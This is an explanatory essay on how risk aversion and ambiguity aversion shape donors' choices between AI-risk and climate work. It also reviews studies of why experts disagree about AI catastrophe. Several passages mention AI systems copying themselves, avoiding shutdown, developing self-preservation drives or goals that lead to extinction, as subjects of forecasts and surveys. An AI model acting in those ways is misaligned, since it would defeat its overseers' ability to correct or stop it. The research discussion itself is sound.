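Ruth and Omar have so far been cautious because they distrusted their probabilities, but people can also be cautious when they trust their probabilities. *Risk aversion* here means giving worse possible results more weight than their probability. Suppose Ruth and Omar return to the original figures, in which the climate programme has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and the AI programme cuts the chance of losing 200,000 units from 5.0% to 4.9%. Both accept these figures and are equally risk averse. They can still choose different programmes, because Ruth may worry that her money will achieve nothing while Omar worries that the world will turn out badly.

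### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak builds up the value of an option from its worst result. The trip to the beach in her earlier example is worth at least 2, with an 80% chance of at least 1 more and a 40% chance of another 3 on top of that. Multiplying each gain by its probability gives 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4, the same expected value as before. *Risk-weighted expected utility* puts each probability through a function r before multiplying:

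value = v₁ + r(p₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(p₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + …

Here v₁ is the worst possible result, v₂ is the next worst, and p₂ is the chance of getting at least v₂. The function r runs from 0 to 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person gives gains less weight than their probability, for instance with r(p) = p². With that function, the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

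The units already measure good, so this caution doesn't come from an extra dollar mattering less to richer people. Buchak's theory permits giving up some expected good just to make the result less uncertain, which is irrational on the orthodox view.

### The same caution applied to two things

Suppose Ruth and Omar both use r(p) = p². Ruth applies it to the difference her donation makes:

- The AI programme has a 0.1% chance of preventing the loss of 200,000 units, so it is worth 0.001² × 200,000 = 0.2.
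- The climate programme is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81.

Omar applies caution to how the world turns out, then calculates how much each programme improves on doing nothing. We assume that the climate benefit is independent of the catastrophe and would remain if the catastrophe occurred.

- If he does nothing, the world is worth −200,000 + 0.95² × 200,000 = −19,500.
- If he funds the AI programme, it is worth −200,000 + 0.951² × 200,000, or about −19,120, which is a gain of 380.
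- If he funds the climate programme, it is worth −200,000 + 0.995² × 100 + 0.95² × 199,900 + 0.855² × 100, or about −19,418, which is a gain of 82.

The climate calculation has more terms because it covers four possible results, depending on whether the catastrophe happens and whether the programme works. If we assume that a catastrophe would wipe out the climate benefit, the gain falls only to 73.

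Ruth therefore ranks climate first, by 81 to 0.2, and Omar ranks AI first, by 380 to 82. Preventing the catastrophe is the best thing Ruth's donation could do, but it is very unlikely, so squaring cuts its weight from one in a thousand to one in a million. Omar considers the catastrophe as the worst outcome for the world. Squaring the 95% chance of avoiding it gives about 90%, which raises the catastrophe's weight from 5% to nearly 10% and makes preventing it almost twice as valuable.

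Ruth and Omar share every credence and every value, and they are equally risk averse. Neither version (c) of the credence explanation nor a difference in risk aversion can therefore account for their disagreement. A survey that measured their credences, values and risk aversion would show no difference between them.

Buchak shows that caution about outcomes seldom favours the safest-looking programme. She compares a steady programme, one that protects against a great loss, and one that offers a long shot at a great gain. When all three have the same expected value, someone who is cautious about outcomes ranks the protection first, the steady programme second and the long shot last. Someone who likes risk reverses this order.

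People who are so cautious that they look almost entirely at the worst case are an exception. They may prefer a small benefit that people would still enjoy during a catastrophe to a lower chance of the catastrophe. Omar is far less cautious than this. He squares probabilities, and he would have to raise them to a power of about 120 to put climate first. Caution about outcomes can also favour climate work if the work makes extreme warming less likely and extreme warming is among the worst things that could happen.

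### When the size of the danger is ambiguous

The same split can appear when the probabilities are ambiguous. Suppose Ruth and Omar both have an α of 0, so they consider only the lowest expected value. They agree that the AI programme removes 2% of the risk, but they know only that the risk is between 0.5% and 10%. The programme therefore cuts the risk by 0.01 to 0.2 percentage points. They give the climate programme an 80 to 100% chance of success.

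Ruth judges each programme by the smallest difference she could make with it. At worst, if the danger is small, the AI programme is worth 0.0001 × 200,000 = 20 units, so she prefers the climate programme, which is worth 80. Omar judges each programme by the lowest expected value the world could have with it, which always occurs where the danger is 10%. Without either programme, that value is −20,000. The AI programme raises it by 400 to −19,600 and the climate programme raises it by 80 to −19,920, so he prefers the AI programme.

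Now suppose Ruth and Omar know that the risk is 5% but not how much of it the programme removes. The programme still cuts the risk by between 0.01 and 0.2 percentage points, but this time they agree.

| What is ambiguous | Judged by | AI programme | Climate programme | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the danger | Difference made | 20 | 80 | Climate |
| The size of the danger | How the world turns out | 400 | 80 | AI |
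| The programme's effect | Difference made | 20 | 80 | Climate |
| The programme's effect | How the world turns out | 20 | 80 | Climate |

When the danger is known, the world without the programme has a single expected value of −10,000, so measuring from that value instead of from zero does not change the ranking.

As under Hill's rule, caution can favour either cause, but here the choice also depends on whether people judge the difference they make or the overall outcome. In real AI work, both the size of the danger and the programme's effect are ambiguous. If the danger might be as high as 10%, Omar would put AI first only if he were sure that the programme removed at least 0.4% of the risk. He can't get that assurance from evidence about how dangerous AI is.

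### The case against caring about one's own difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that Ruth's kind of caution isn't purely benevolent, though it seems natural in a donor. In their sense, a benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. They describe a rescuer who hopes that a landslide is severe. In a severe landslide, he would save six people and 14 others would die. In a mild one, he would save two and only one would die. His hope does no harm because he can't affect the severity, but preferences of this kind become a problem when they affect what people do.

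Here is a version of their main example with Ruth's risk function. The results depend on a fair coin toss, and the table gives the value of the world.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Safe donation | 20 | 10 |
| Risky donation | 10 | 30 |

The safe donation adds 10 units either way, so Ruth values it at 10. The risky one adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails, so she values it at 0.5² × 30 = 7.5 and chooses the safe one. But the safe donation leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20, while the risky one leaves it with an even chance of 10 or 30. The risky donation *stochastically dominates* the safe one, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of good and more likely to reach some. It is hard to see how someone who cared only about the world could choose the safe donation.

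A second problem arises when several people act. Suppose two donors can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to losing half a life, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. With Ruth's function, a risky project is worth 0.5² × 4 = 1 and a safe one 1.5, so both donors choose the safe project and together do good equal to saving three lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

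Ambiguity aversion can lead to the same result. Suppose two donors can each bet on a ball drawn from one of two urns. The known urn is half black and half red, and the unknown urn is between 40% and 60% black, with the rest red. One donor bets on black and the other on red. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and 12 with the unknown one. If each donor judges a bet by its lowest possible expected value, the known urn is worth 5 lives and the unknown one 4.8, so both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them will win, so together they save 10 lives, when they would have saved 12 if both had chosen the unknown urn.

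Purely benevolent people sometimes get bad results too, for instance because they guess wrongly what others will do. Greaves and her co-authors reply that in their cases everyone can have accurate beliefs, so only the preferences are at fault. They admit that this second argument isn't conclusive. One of their examples shows that two people who care only about outcomes can also end up with a result that is certain to be worse if one is more risk averse than the other.

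They suspect that people who are cautious in Ruth's way want their own lives to mean something. If Ruth chose by ordinary expected value, she would put climate first only if she valued having made a difference at more than 122 units, which is more than the 100 units of good the climate programme does when it works. Version (c) would then cover her disagreement with Omar, if we counted her having made a difference as part of the outcome. But few donors would be comfortable saying that their own part in helping people mattered more than the help.

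### Replies and repairs

These arguments don't show that Ruth has chosen the wrong programme. In the standing example, neither programme stochastically dominates the other, because the AI programme makes the catastrophe less likely while only the climate programme offers any chance of a result above zero. Ruth could reject dominated options and otherwise stay as cautious as she likes.

That escape may fail once we include everything else that might happen in the world. As Buchak notes, the philosopher Christian Tarsney has shown that if the rest of the world is uncertain enough, in a precise technical sense, the option with the higher expected value can dominate the other. A comment on Duffy's 2023 report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* quotes Tarsney as concluding that this probably favours work against existential risks whenever such work has the higher expected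 value, but that other reasonable estimates could reverse this. The commenter objects that the argument needs a large amount of value elsewhere that is statistically independent of what the donor does. Uncertainty about how to measure welfare, for example, affects the value of everything at once.

Ruth might also say that she can estimate what her donation will do but has no idea how good the world will be overall. That is a sensible reason to think in terms of the difference her donation makes, but a weaker reason to be *cautious* about that difference, because she would then ignore whether her donation helps when things are going badly or well. In the coin example, the risky donation looked bad to her only because she ignored that it helps when help is most needed.

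Her attitude also isn't necessarily self-centred. If governments spent a fortune preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen, many people would call the money wasted, whoever had paid. But the same standard would make fire insurance a waste for anyone whose house never burns down.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has some sympathy for Ruth's attitude but objects to how she measures a difference. She compares every option with doing nothing, which gives inaction a special status. Suppose a donation and doing nothing each have an even chance of leading to a tornado through unpredictable side effects, but in different circumstances. Ruth would still see the donation as a gamble that might cause a tornado or prevent one, and being cautious, she would rather do nothing. Since almost any action has side effects like these, her rule could stop her from doing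 much at all.

One of his repairs matches each option's worst possible result with the worst result of doing nothing, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. In the coin example, doing nothing leads to 0 or 10, the safe donation to 10 or 20, and the risky donation to 10 or 30. The safe donation now adds 10 in both cases and the risky one adds 10 or 20, so Ruth chooses the risky one. In the standing example, climate still leads by 81 to 0.2 under this repair, so she can avoid choosing dominated options without changing her mind about AI.

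The repair doesn't help the two donors with the safe and risky projects, who would both still choose the safe option. It also makes Ruth's choice depend on the welfare of people and animals that her donation can't affect, which removes much of the appeal of thinking about differences. Some of St Jules's other repairs compare each option with every alternative instead of with inaction, and these can favour long shots even more than expected value does.

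### Rethink Priorities' results

The running example has only two programmes and invented numbers. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, applied several kinds of caution to more detailed estimates for global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It didn't include climate work, so malaria nets are the closest comparison it offers to Ruth's choice.

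Duffy modelled two types of project to reduce existential risk. The risky type is less likely to have any effect and might well backfire, but it does more good in expectation. The conservative type is more likely to help and less likely to do harm. The table uses the revised figures from November 2023 and the assumption that the projects' effects would last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores are powers of ten, so for every $1,000 spent, a score of 3 means 1,000 units of good and a score of −3 means 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column can be compared.

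| Project | Expected value | Cautious about difference made | Cautious about outcomes | Cautious about outcomes and averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5.0 | −5.3 | 4.3 | −4.2 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4.6 | −3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Moderate caution about the difference made moves both of Duffy's existential-risk projects from the best options to the worst. They score below zero because they can backfire, whereas the AI programme that Ruth scored at 0.2 could not. Suppose the AI programme had a 0.2% chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of causing it. It would still cut the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points, so Omar would still value it at 380. Ruth would value it at −200,000 + 0.999² × 200,000 + 0.002² × 200,000, or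 −399, and so think it much worse than doing nothing.

The report measures caution by how likely saving 1,000 people would have to be before someone chose it over saving 10 for certain. For someone who maximizes expected value, 1% is enough. In one of the models, someone who requires at least 3% would not fund any of the existential-risk projects. Ruth, with r(p) = p², would require 10%. If we consider only functions that raise p to some power, anyone who requires more than about 1.6% would put climate first in the standing example, so even a slight aversion to making no difference can reverse the ranking.

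The results depend on what counts as making a difference. In the second column, a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe. Duffy also tried counting a lower probability of catastrophe as a difference in itself, with strong aversion to ambiguity about the size of the reduction. The conservative project then scored 4.4, and the risky one still scored −5.1. If Ruth counted cutting the probability from 5.0% to 4.9% as a difference made by her donation, the AI programme would give her a certain 200 units, and she would have no reason for caution about her own contribution.

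Caution about outcomes favoured existential-risk work less than Buchak's comparison might suggest. Both projects stayed ahead of malaria nets, but the risky one's lead fell from about 5,000 times to 1,000 times. One possible reason is that the model's terrible outcomes included both catastrophe and worlds in which vast numbers of hens and shrimp suffer intensely.

Caution can also affect the choice between projects within a cause. In expectation, campaigns for road safety laws in poor countries do about as much good as malaria nets, but they have only about a 24% chance of success. Low to moderate caution about the difference one makes cuts their value relative to nets by at least half. The same reasoning would push Ruth away from lobbying for a carbon tax and towards climate projects with surer but smaller effects.

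These results depend heavily on guesses. If the existential-risk projects' effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, the conservative project scores 2.8 by expected value and ranks below the hen campaigns. The report also leaves out diminishing returns and most indirect effects. Its scores show how much a ranking depends on the kind of caution used, but they aren't good evidence of how much any project is worth.

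### Tiny probabilities

Some people who reject long shots object to letting a minute chance of an enormous benefit decide what they do. By expected value, a one in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people is worth 12 lives, which beats a 99% chance of saving 10. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* gives a version of *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger who claims magical powers asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Similarly, if there is some chance that microscopic particles are conscious, their welfare might outweigh everyone else's because there are so many of them.

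One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, and the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If a 5% risk of catastrophe consists of a million equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in 20 million, and someone who considered them one at a time could ignore them all.

Risk-weighting is less drastic. Ruth's function gives a one in a billion chance a weight of one in a billion billion, but a large enough reward would still make up for the lower weight.

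The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended accepting these long shots in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). His main argument, roughly, starts with saving one life for certain. Multiplying the number of lives by ten while reducing the probability by 1% of its value seems a clear improvement. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 2 in a billion, but the number of lives is unimaginably large. If each step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, we have to deny that "better than" carries over or accept that at some step, ten times as many lives isn't worth a 1% reduction in the chance of saving them.

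The second answer isn't absurd, since someone may think there is a limit to how good the world can be, and that beyond a certain number of lives, having ten times as many adds very little. But that reason for rejecting the stranger's offer doesn't justify rejecting work on AI risk, whose potential benefits are far smaller.

Only the chance that Omar's own donation prevents the catastrophe could be small enough to ignore. The risk of catastrophe itself is not tiny, at 5% before the programme and 4.9% after it. As Greaves and colleagues point out, dismissing AI work on the grounds that one's own donation is so unlikely to matter again means judging by the difference one makes.

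### Donors, governments and movements

How small that chance is depends on who is acting. Suppose a thousand people fund the AI programme by giving a dollar each, and the cut in risk is proportional to the money. Each donor then has a one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe. If they all ignore chances below one in 100,000, none of them will give, although each would count the benefit of funding the whole programme alone. Real programmes cost far more, so someone with a thousand dollars to give is probably in the same position as these one-dollar donors.

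Risk-weighting has a similar effect. If the thousand donors judge by the difference they make, they value their gifts at 0.0002 units in total, compared with 0.2 for a single donor who pays for everything. If they judge by how the world turns out, each gift is worth about 0.38 units and the total is still 380. The climate programme keeps its value of 81 even when they judge by the difference they make, because every dollar has a 90% chance of doing some good.

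A large actor can therefore rank the programmes differently from a small one with the same attitude to risk. Suppose a donor who judges programmes by the difference she makes is only slightly cautious, raising probabilities to the power 1.2. She values the AI programme at 50 and the climate programme at 88. A government with the same attitude could perhaps fund fifty such AI programmes and remove the whole 5% risk. It would value removing the risk at about 5,500 and fifty climate programmes at 4,500 at most. With Ruth's stronger caution, even the government would put climate first.

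A movement is harder to classify, because its members can ask what they each achieve or what they achieve together. Buchak leaves open which question donors should ask. If members are cautious about their joint difference, they avoid the problem of the two donors who both played safe. But Greaves and her co-authors ask why the group should include only those members. If it included everyone whose actions affect the world, caution about its contribution would be almost the same as caution about how the world turns out.

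The choice of question also affects how people should divide their money. Suppose two charities have the same expected value, but either might fail, and their successes are independent. A cautious donor who considers only her own gift will split it to reduce the chance of achieving nothing. Buchak shows that if she instead considers everyone's donations together, and knows that the others favour one charity by at least the amount she has to give, she should give everything to the other. By that reasoning, a donor who thought climate and AI work equally good in expectation, and saw far more money going to climate, could give only to AI work out of caution.

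## What studies of real disagreements show

In theory, Ruth and Omar could rank the two programmes differently for many reasons, but we need studies of people who actually disagree to learn which reasons are common. Researchers have done several such studies on AI risk, and they mostly trace the disagreement to beliefs about what will happen and why. None of the main studies asked people to rank AI against climate change.

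### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to work out why. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a later version of the study, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

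The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Any of a wider set of severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

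The groups barely moved towards each other, and many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Laziness and misunderstanding don't explain this well, because both groups spent many hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same lack of movement in the larger 2022 tournament.

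People in adversarial collaborations often keep their beliefs, but not always. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had tried the method in other fields. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars could run a study together to find out when each side's theory held, which nobody can do with an existential catastrophe.

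### Why no single question would settle it

The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change how likely people thought a catastrophe was by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

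An invented example shows why even a good question may do little to settle a disagreement. A concerned participant puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and the probability of a worrying test result at 50%. He would move to 25% if the result came and to 15% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.12% and the probability of the worrying result at 5%. She would move to 1.2% if it came and to about 0.06% if it didn't.

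- After a worrying result, the gap between them grows from 19.9 points to 23.8, even though the sceptic's credence has risen tenfold.
- After a reassuring result, the gap shrinks to 14.9 points.

The concerned participant's own odds imply an average gap of 19.4 points once the question is answered, so he expects the answer to narrow the gap by only half a point. Evidence can matter to both people without bringing them much closer together. The institute also argues that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

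The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers can align AI systems with human wishes, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers may be sensible, since informed peers are a source of evidence, but it means a group can hold its position partly because everyone in it is waiting for the others to change their minds.

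### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about the rest

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The study defined it as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The sceptics were slightly more confident that it would arrive, so the groups' disagreement about catastrophe must come almost entirely from later steps in the causal chain. If we divide each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of powerful AI, the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. These figures are rough because a ratio of medians may not match any one person's view.

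Participants differed over how long powerful AI would take to far surpass human abilities in every relevant area, and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also differed over whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI and how well society would respond to the danger. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as cognitive ones, and that many odd tasks would still require people.

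The groups' forecasts were much closer on the long-term question, which covered large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. Because that question covers both a longer period and more kinds of harm, the two medians don't show how much each change matters. They do show that the sceptics were concerned about AI, and many of them regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

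People who agree about the eventual harm can still set different priorities if they expect it at different times. The groups' median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world are 405 years apart. At a discount rate of 2% a year, that delay divides the weight of a loss by about 3,000. A sceptic who refuses to discount might still leave the problem to later generations, who will know more about it.

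### How far to trust a long argument

The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast the future. The sceptics have a point, because ten independent premises that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents when humans reached them.

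Readers of the institute's summary argued about whether this was a difference in how people reason. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while people who don't can point to the record. On that view, the concerned group used long arguments because their conclusion required them, and might distrust such arguments on other topics. Another reader replied that needing long arguments doesn't make them more reliable, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records is a bad sign.

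Counting steps can also favour either side. According to a third reader, the concerned group began its summary of its own position by claiming that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out of their summary of that position. If survival needs ten things to go right, multiplying their probabilities makes survival look unlikely too. The disagreement is then partly about whether extinction or survival needs the long explanation, which is similar to the dispute about base rates between Cowen and Alexander.

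### How accurate the forecasters have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts of 169 participants with the results of 38 shorter-term questions from the 2022 tournament. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

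| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results should make us trust the superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress less, and faster progress leaves society less time to prepare. But the results don't show that the superforecasters are also wrong about extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, and their very low risk estimates came from later steps, which no benchmark directly tests. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation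 between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-term risks.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Because these errors concern remedies, they are a reason to lower some effect credences about climate work, at least for programmes that depend on these two technologies. Two technologies are too few to show that people expect too much of climate work in general. The same institute's forecasters also did not make comparable forecasts about the effects of AI safety work.

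Few individual forecasters in either group were more accurate than a simple algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. For someone in Ruth's position, the median of many forecasts is therefore usually a better guide than the most impressive single forecaster, but there is no sign yet that using the median makes extinction forecasts reliable.

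### What podcast guests disagree about

The 2023 study involved only 22 people. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the same kind of explanation in a much larger body of conversation, the first 493 episodes (2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which is known for long interviews with scientists and technologists. Two language models analyzed the episodes separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision.

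The models listed the premises behind each guest's conclusions about AI, including unstated ones the argument needed, and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared arguments by guests who may never have met. On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, which gave 9,182 opposing pairs from different guests. In 7,526 of those pairs (82%), one person could not consistently have held both conclusions.

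For each of these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for *root* disagreements, which would remain if the others disappeared. They compared the types of root disagreement with the types of premise that guests used. If guests disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
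| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Guests talked most about current facts but were far more likely to disagree about causes and predictions. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AI systems could make a failure recoverable.

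Pessimists built longer arguments across all the topics, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for optimists. The difference is in the same direction as in the 2023 study, but it is tiny and gives little support to the idea that the two sides have very different tastes in argument.

There is less evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because each optimistic conclusion appears in up to 106 pairs. Koçak and her co-authors allowed for this in their margins of error, and the main pattern held. Causal disagreements, for example, were still between 6 and 17 points more common than would be expected from the mix of premises. Two human reviewers also checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and had no reservations about 196. They did not check how the models sorted the disagreements between arguments, and that sorting produced the shares in the table.

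Guests also leave many of their values unstated, so the disagreements that matter most might be missing from a transcript. The models were meant to recover unstated premises, and they classed 42.5% of the value premises as unstated. The method also picked out disagreements over values in debates about AI companions. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements but doubted that comfort from a machine was as good as human contact. About a third of all disagreements on that topic were over values, but the sample was too small to show that this share was higher than the mix of premises would predict.

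The more serious problem for our purposes is that the method identifies disagreements by finding incompatible claims. If Ruth valued the AI catastrophe at a loss of 50,000 units and Omar at 200,000, both would still tell an interviewer that extinction is unacceptable. The models would detect no disagreement about values, although this difference alone reverses the ranking in the standing example. Koçak and colleagues therefore have good evidence that podcast guests seldom argue about whether a catastrophe would be bad, but much less evidence about whether the guests agree on how bad it would be compared with other things.

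Their category of causal claims also combines credences about how likely a catastrophe is with credences about how to make it less likely, and donors need to separate the two. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. Someone who believes this will consider a catastrophe less likely, but may also think that funding better assistants is a good way to lower the probability further.

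### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The "tool" group also wanted AGI built sooner than the other group did.

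Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. In his sample, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 15% of the experts who knew about *scalable oversight* (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

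People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), statistically accounting for only about 5% of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field partly tested this by giving each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story. None of the readings had a clear effect on what people believed. A few minutes with an article is a weak test of whether deeper knowledge would persuade anyone, but the result does not support the theory that scepticism is mostly ignorance.

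The sample has other weaknesses. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only 87 reached the last part of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded his work. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer, so his percentages are a poor guide to the whole field. The clusters he found may well be real, though.

### From the size of a risk to a priority

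All of these studies are about how dangerous AI is, and none had participants choose between AI and climate work. The 2023 study also can't show how much of the ordinary disagreement about AI comes from different credences about outcomes, because the organisers chose participants whose probabilities differed. Choosing people who gave the same probability but funded different causes would have tested the credence explanation better, and might have revealed quite different reasons for disagreement.

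In the standing example, the AI programme must cut the risk by 0.045 percentage points to match the climate programme. That is less than a four-hundredth of the risk on the concerned group's figure of 20%, and more than a third of it on the sceptics' figure of 0.12%. If the programme removed a fiftieth of whatever risk there was, it would be worth 800 units on the concerned group's figure and about 5 on the sceptics', so the two groups would rank the programmes in opposite orders even if they agreed about everything else. A gap that wide is enough to explain a difference in priorities, but that doesn't show that such gaps are the usual cause. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 10% would value the same programme at 200 and 400 units, and both would put AI first.

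Field's survey is slightly more relevant to priorities. Of his respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Because these figures total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They evidently thought that a risk could be overstated and still deserve specialists' attention. The survey didn't cover whether donors should fund work on that risk ahead of something else.

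The Delphi study of 24 AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives two more reasons not to infer priorities from the size of a risk. Its experts estimated each chance of catastrophe twice, first under business as usual and then assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The difference between the two estimates is a rough effect credence for society as a whole.

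- For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the chance fell from 21.5% to about 12%.
- For competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, it fell from 16.6% to about 7%.

The experts had rated these two risks equally severe on average, but expected effort to remove well over half of the risk from competition and somewhat less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities. This difference might justify putting competition first, but the researchers deliberately left the efforts vague, so experts may have imagined very different policies. Nobody estimated what the efforts would cost either, so we can't calculate what another dollar would achieve.

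The experts also named the three risks that concerned them most, and their choices only partly matched the severity ratings. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and were also rated among the most severe. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Concern may measure something that severity leaves out, but the difference may also just reflect who answered each question, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, while everyone chose concerns from the full list.

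A direct test would have to record the probabilities people assign and the values they hold, alongside their rankings. It would also need people who agree on some of these and differ on others. Otherwise, probabilities and rankings could be strongly correlated because people in each camp take both from their friends.

### Vague experts and quarrelling experts

In experiments on ambiguity, researchers give all participants the same information about the probabilities and test whether the kind of uncertainty changes their choices.

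Suppose Ruth asks two experts how large a risk is. They might both say it is somewhere between 1% and 9%, or one might say 1% and the other 9%. The α-maximin rule treats these cases alike if she uses the same range in both, because it considers only the highest and lowest expected values. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson reported three studies in which people generally preferred experts who agreed on a vague estimate over experts who gave conflicting precise ones, and found the conflicting experts less credible. But when the possible outcome was bad, people's preferences were split almost evenly, so his results don't show that most people would prefer vague agreement about a catastrophe.

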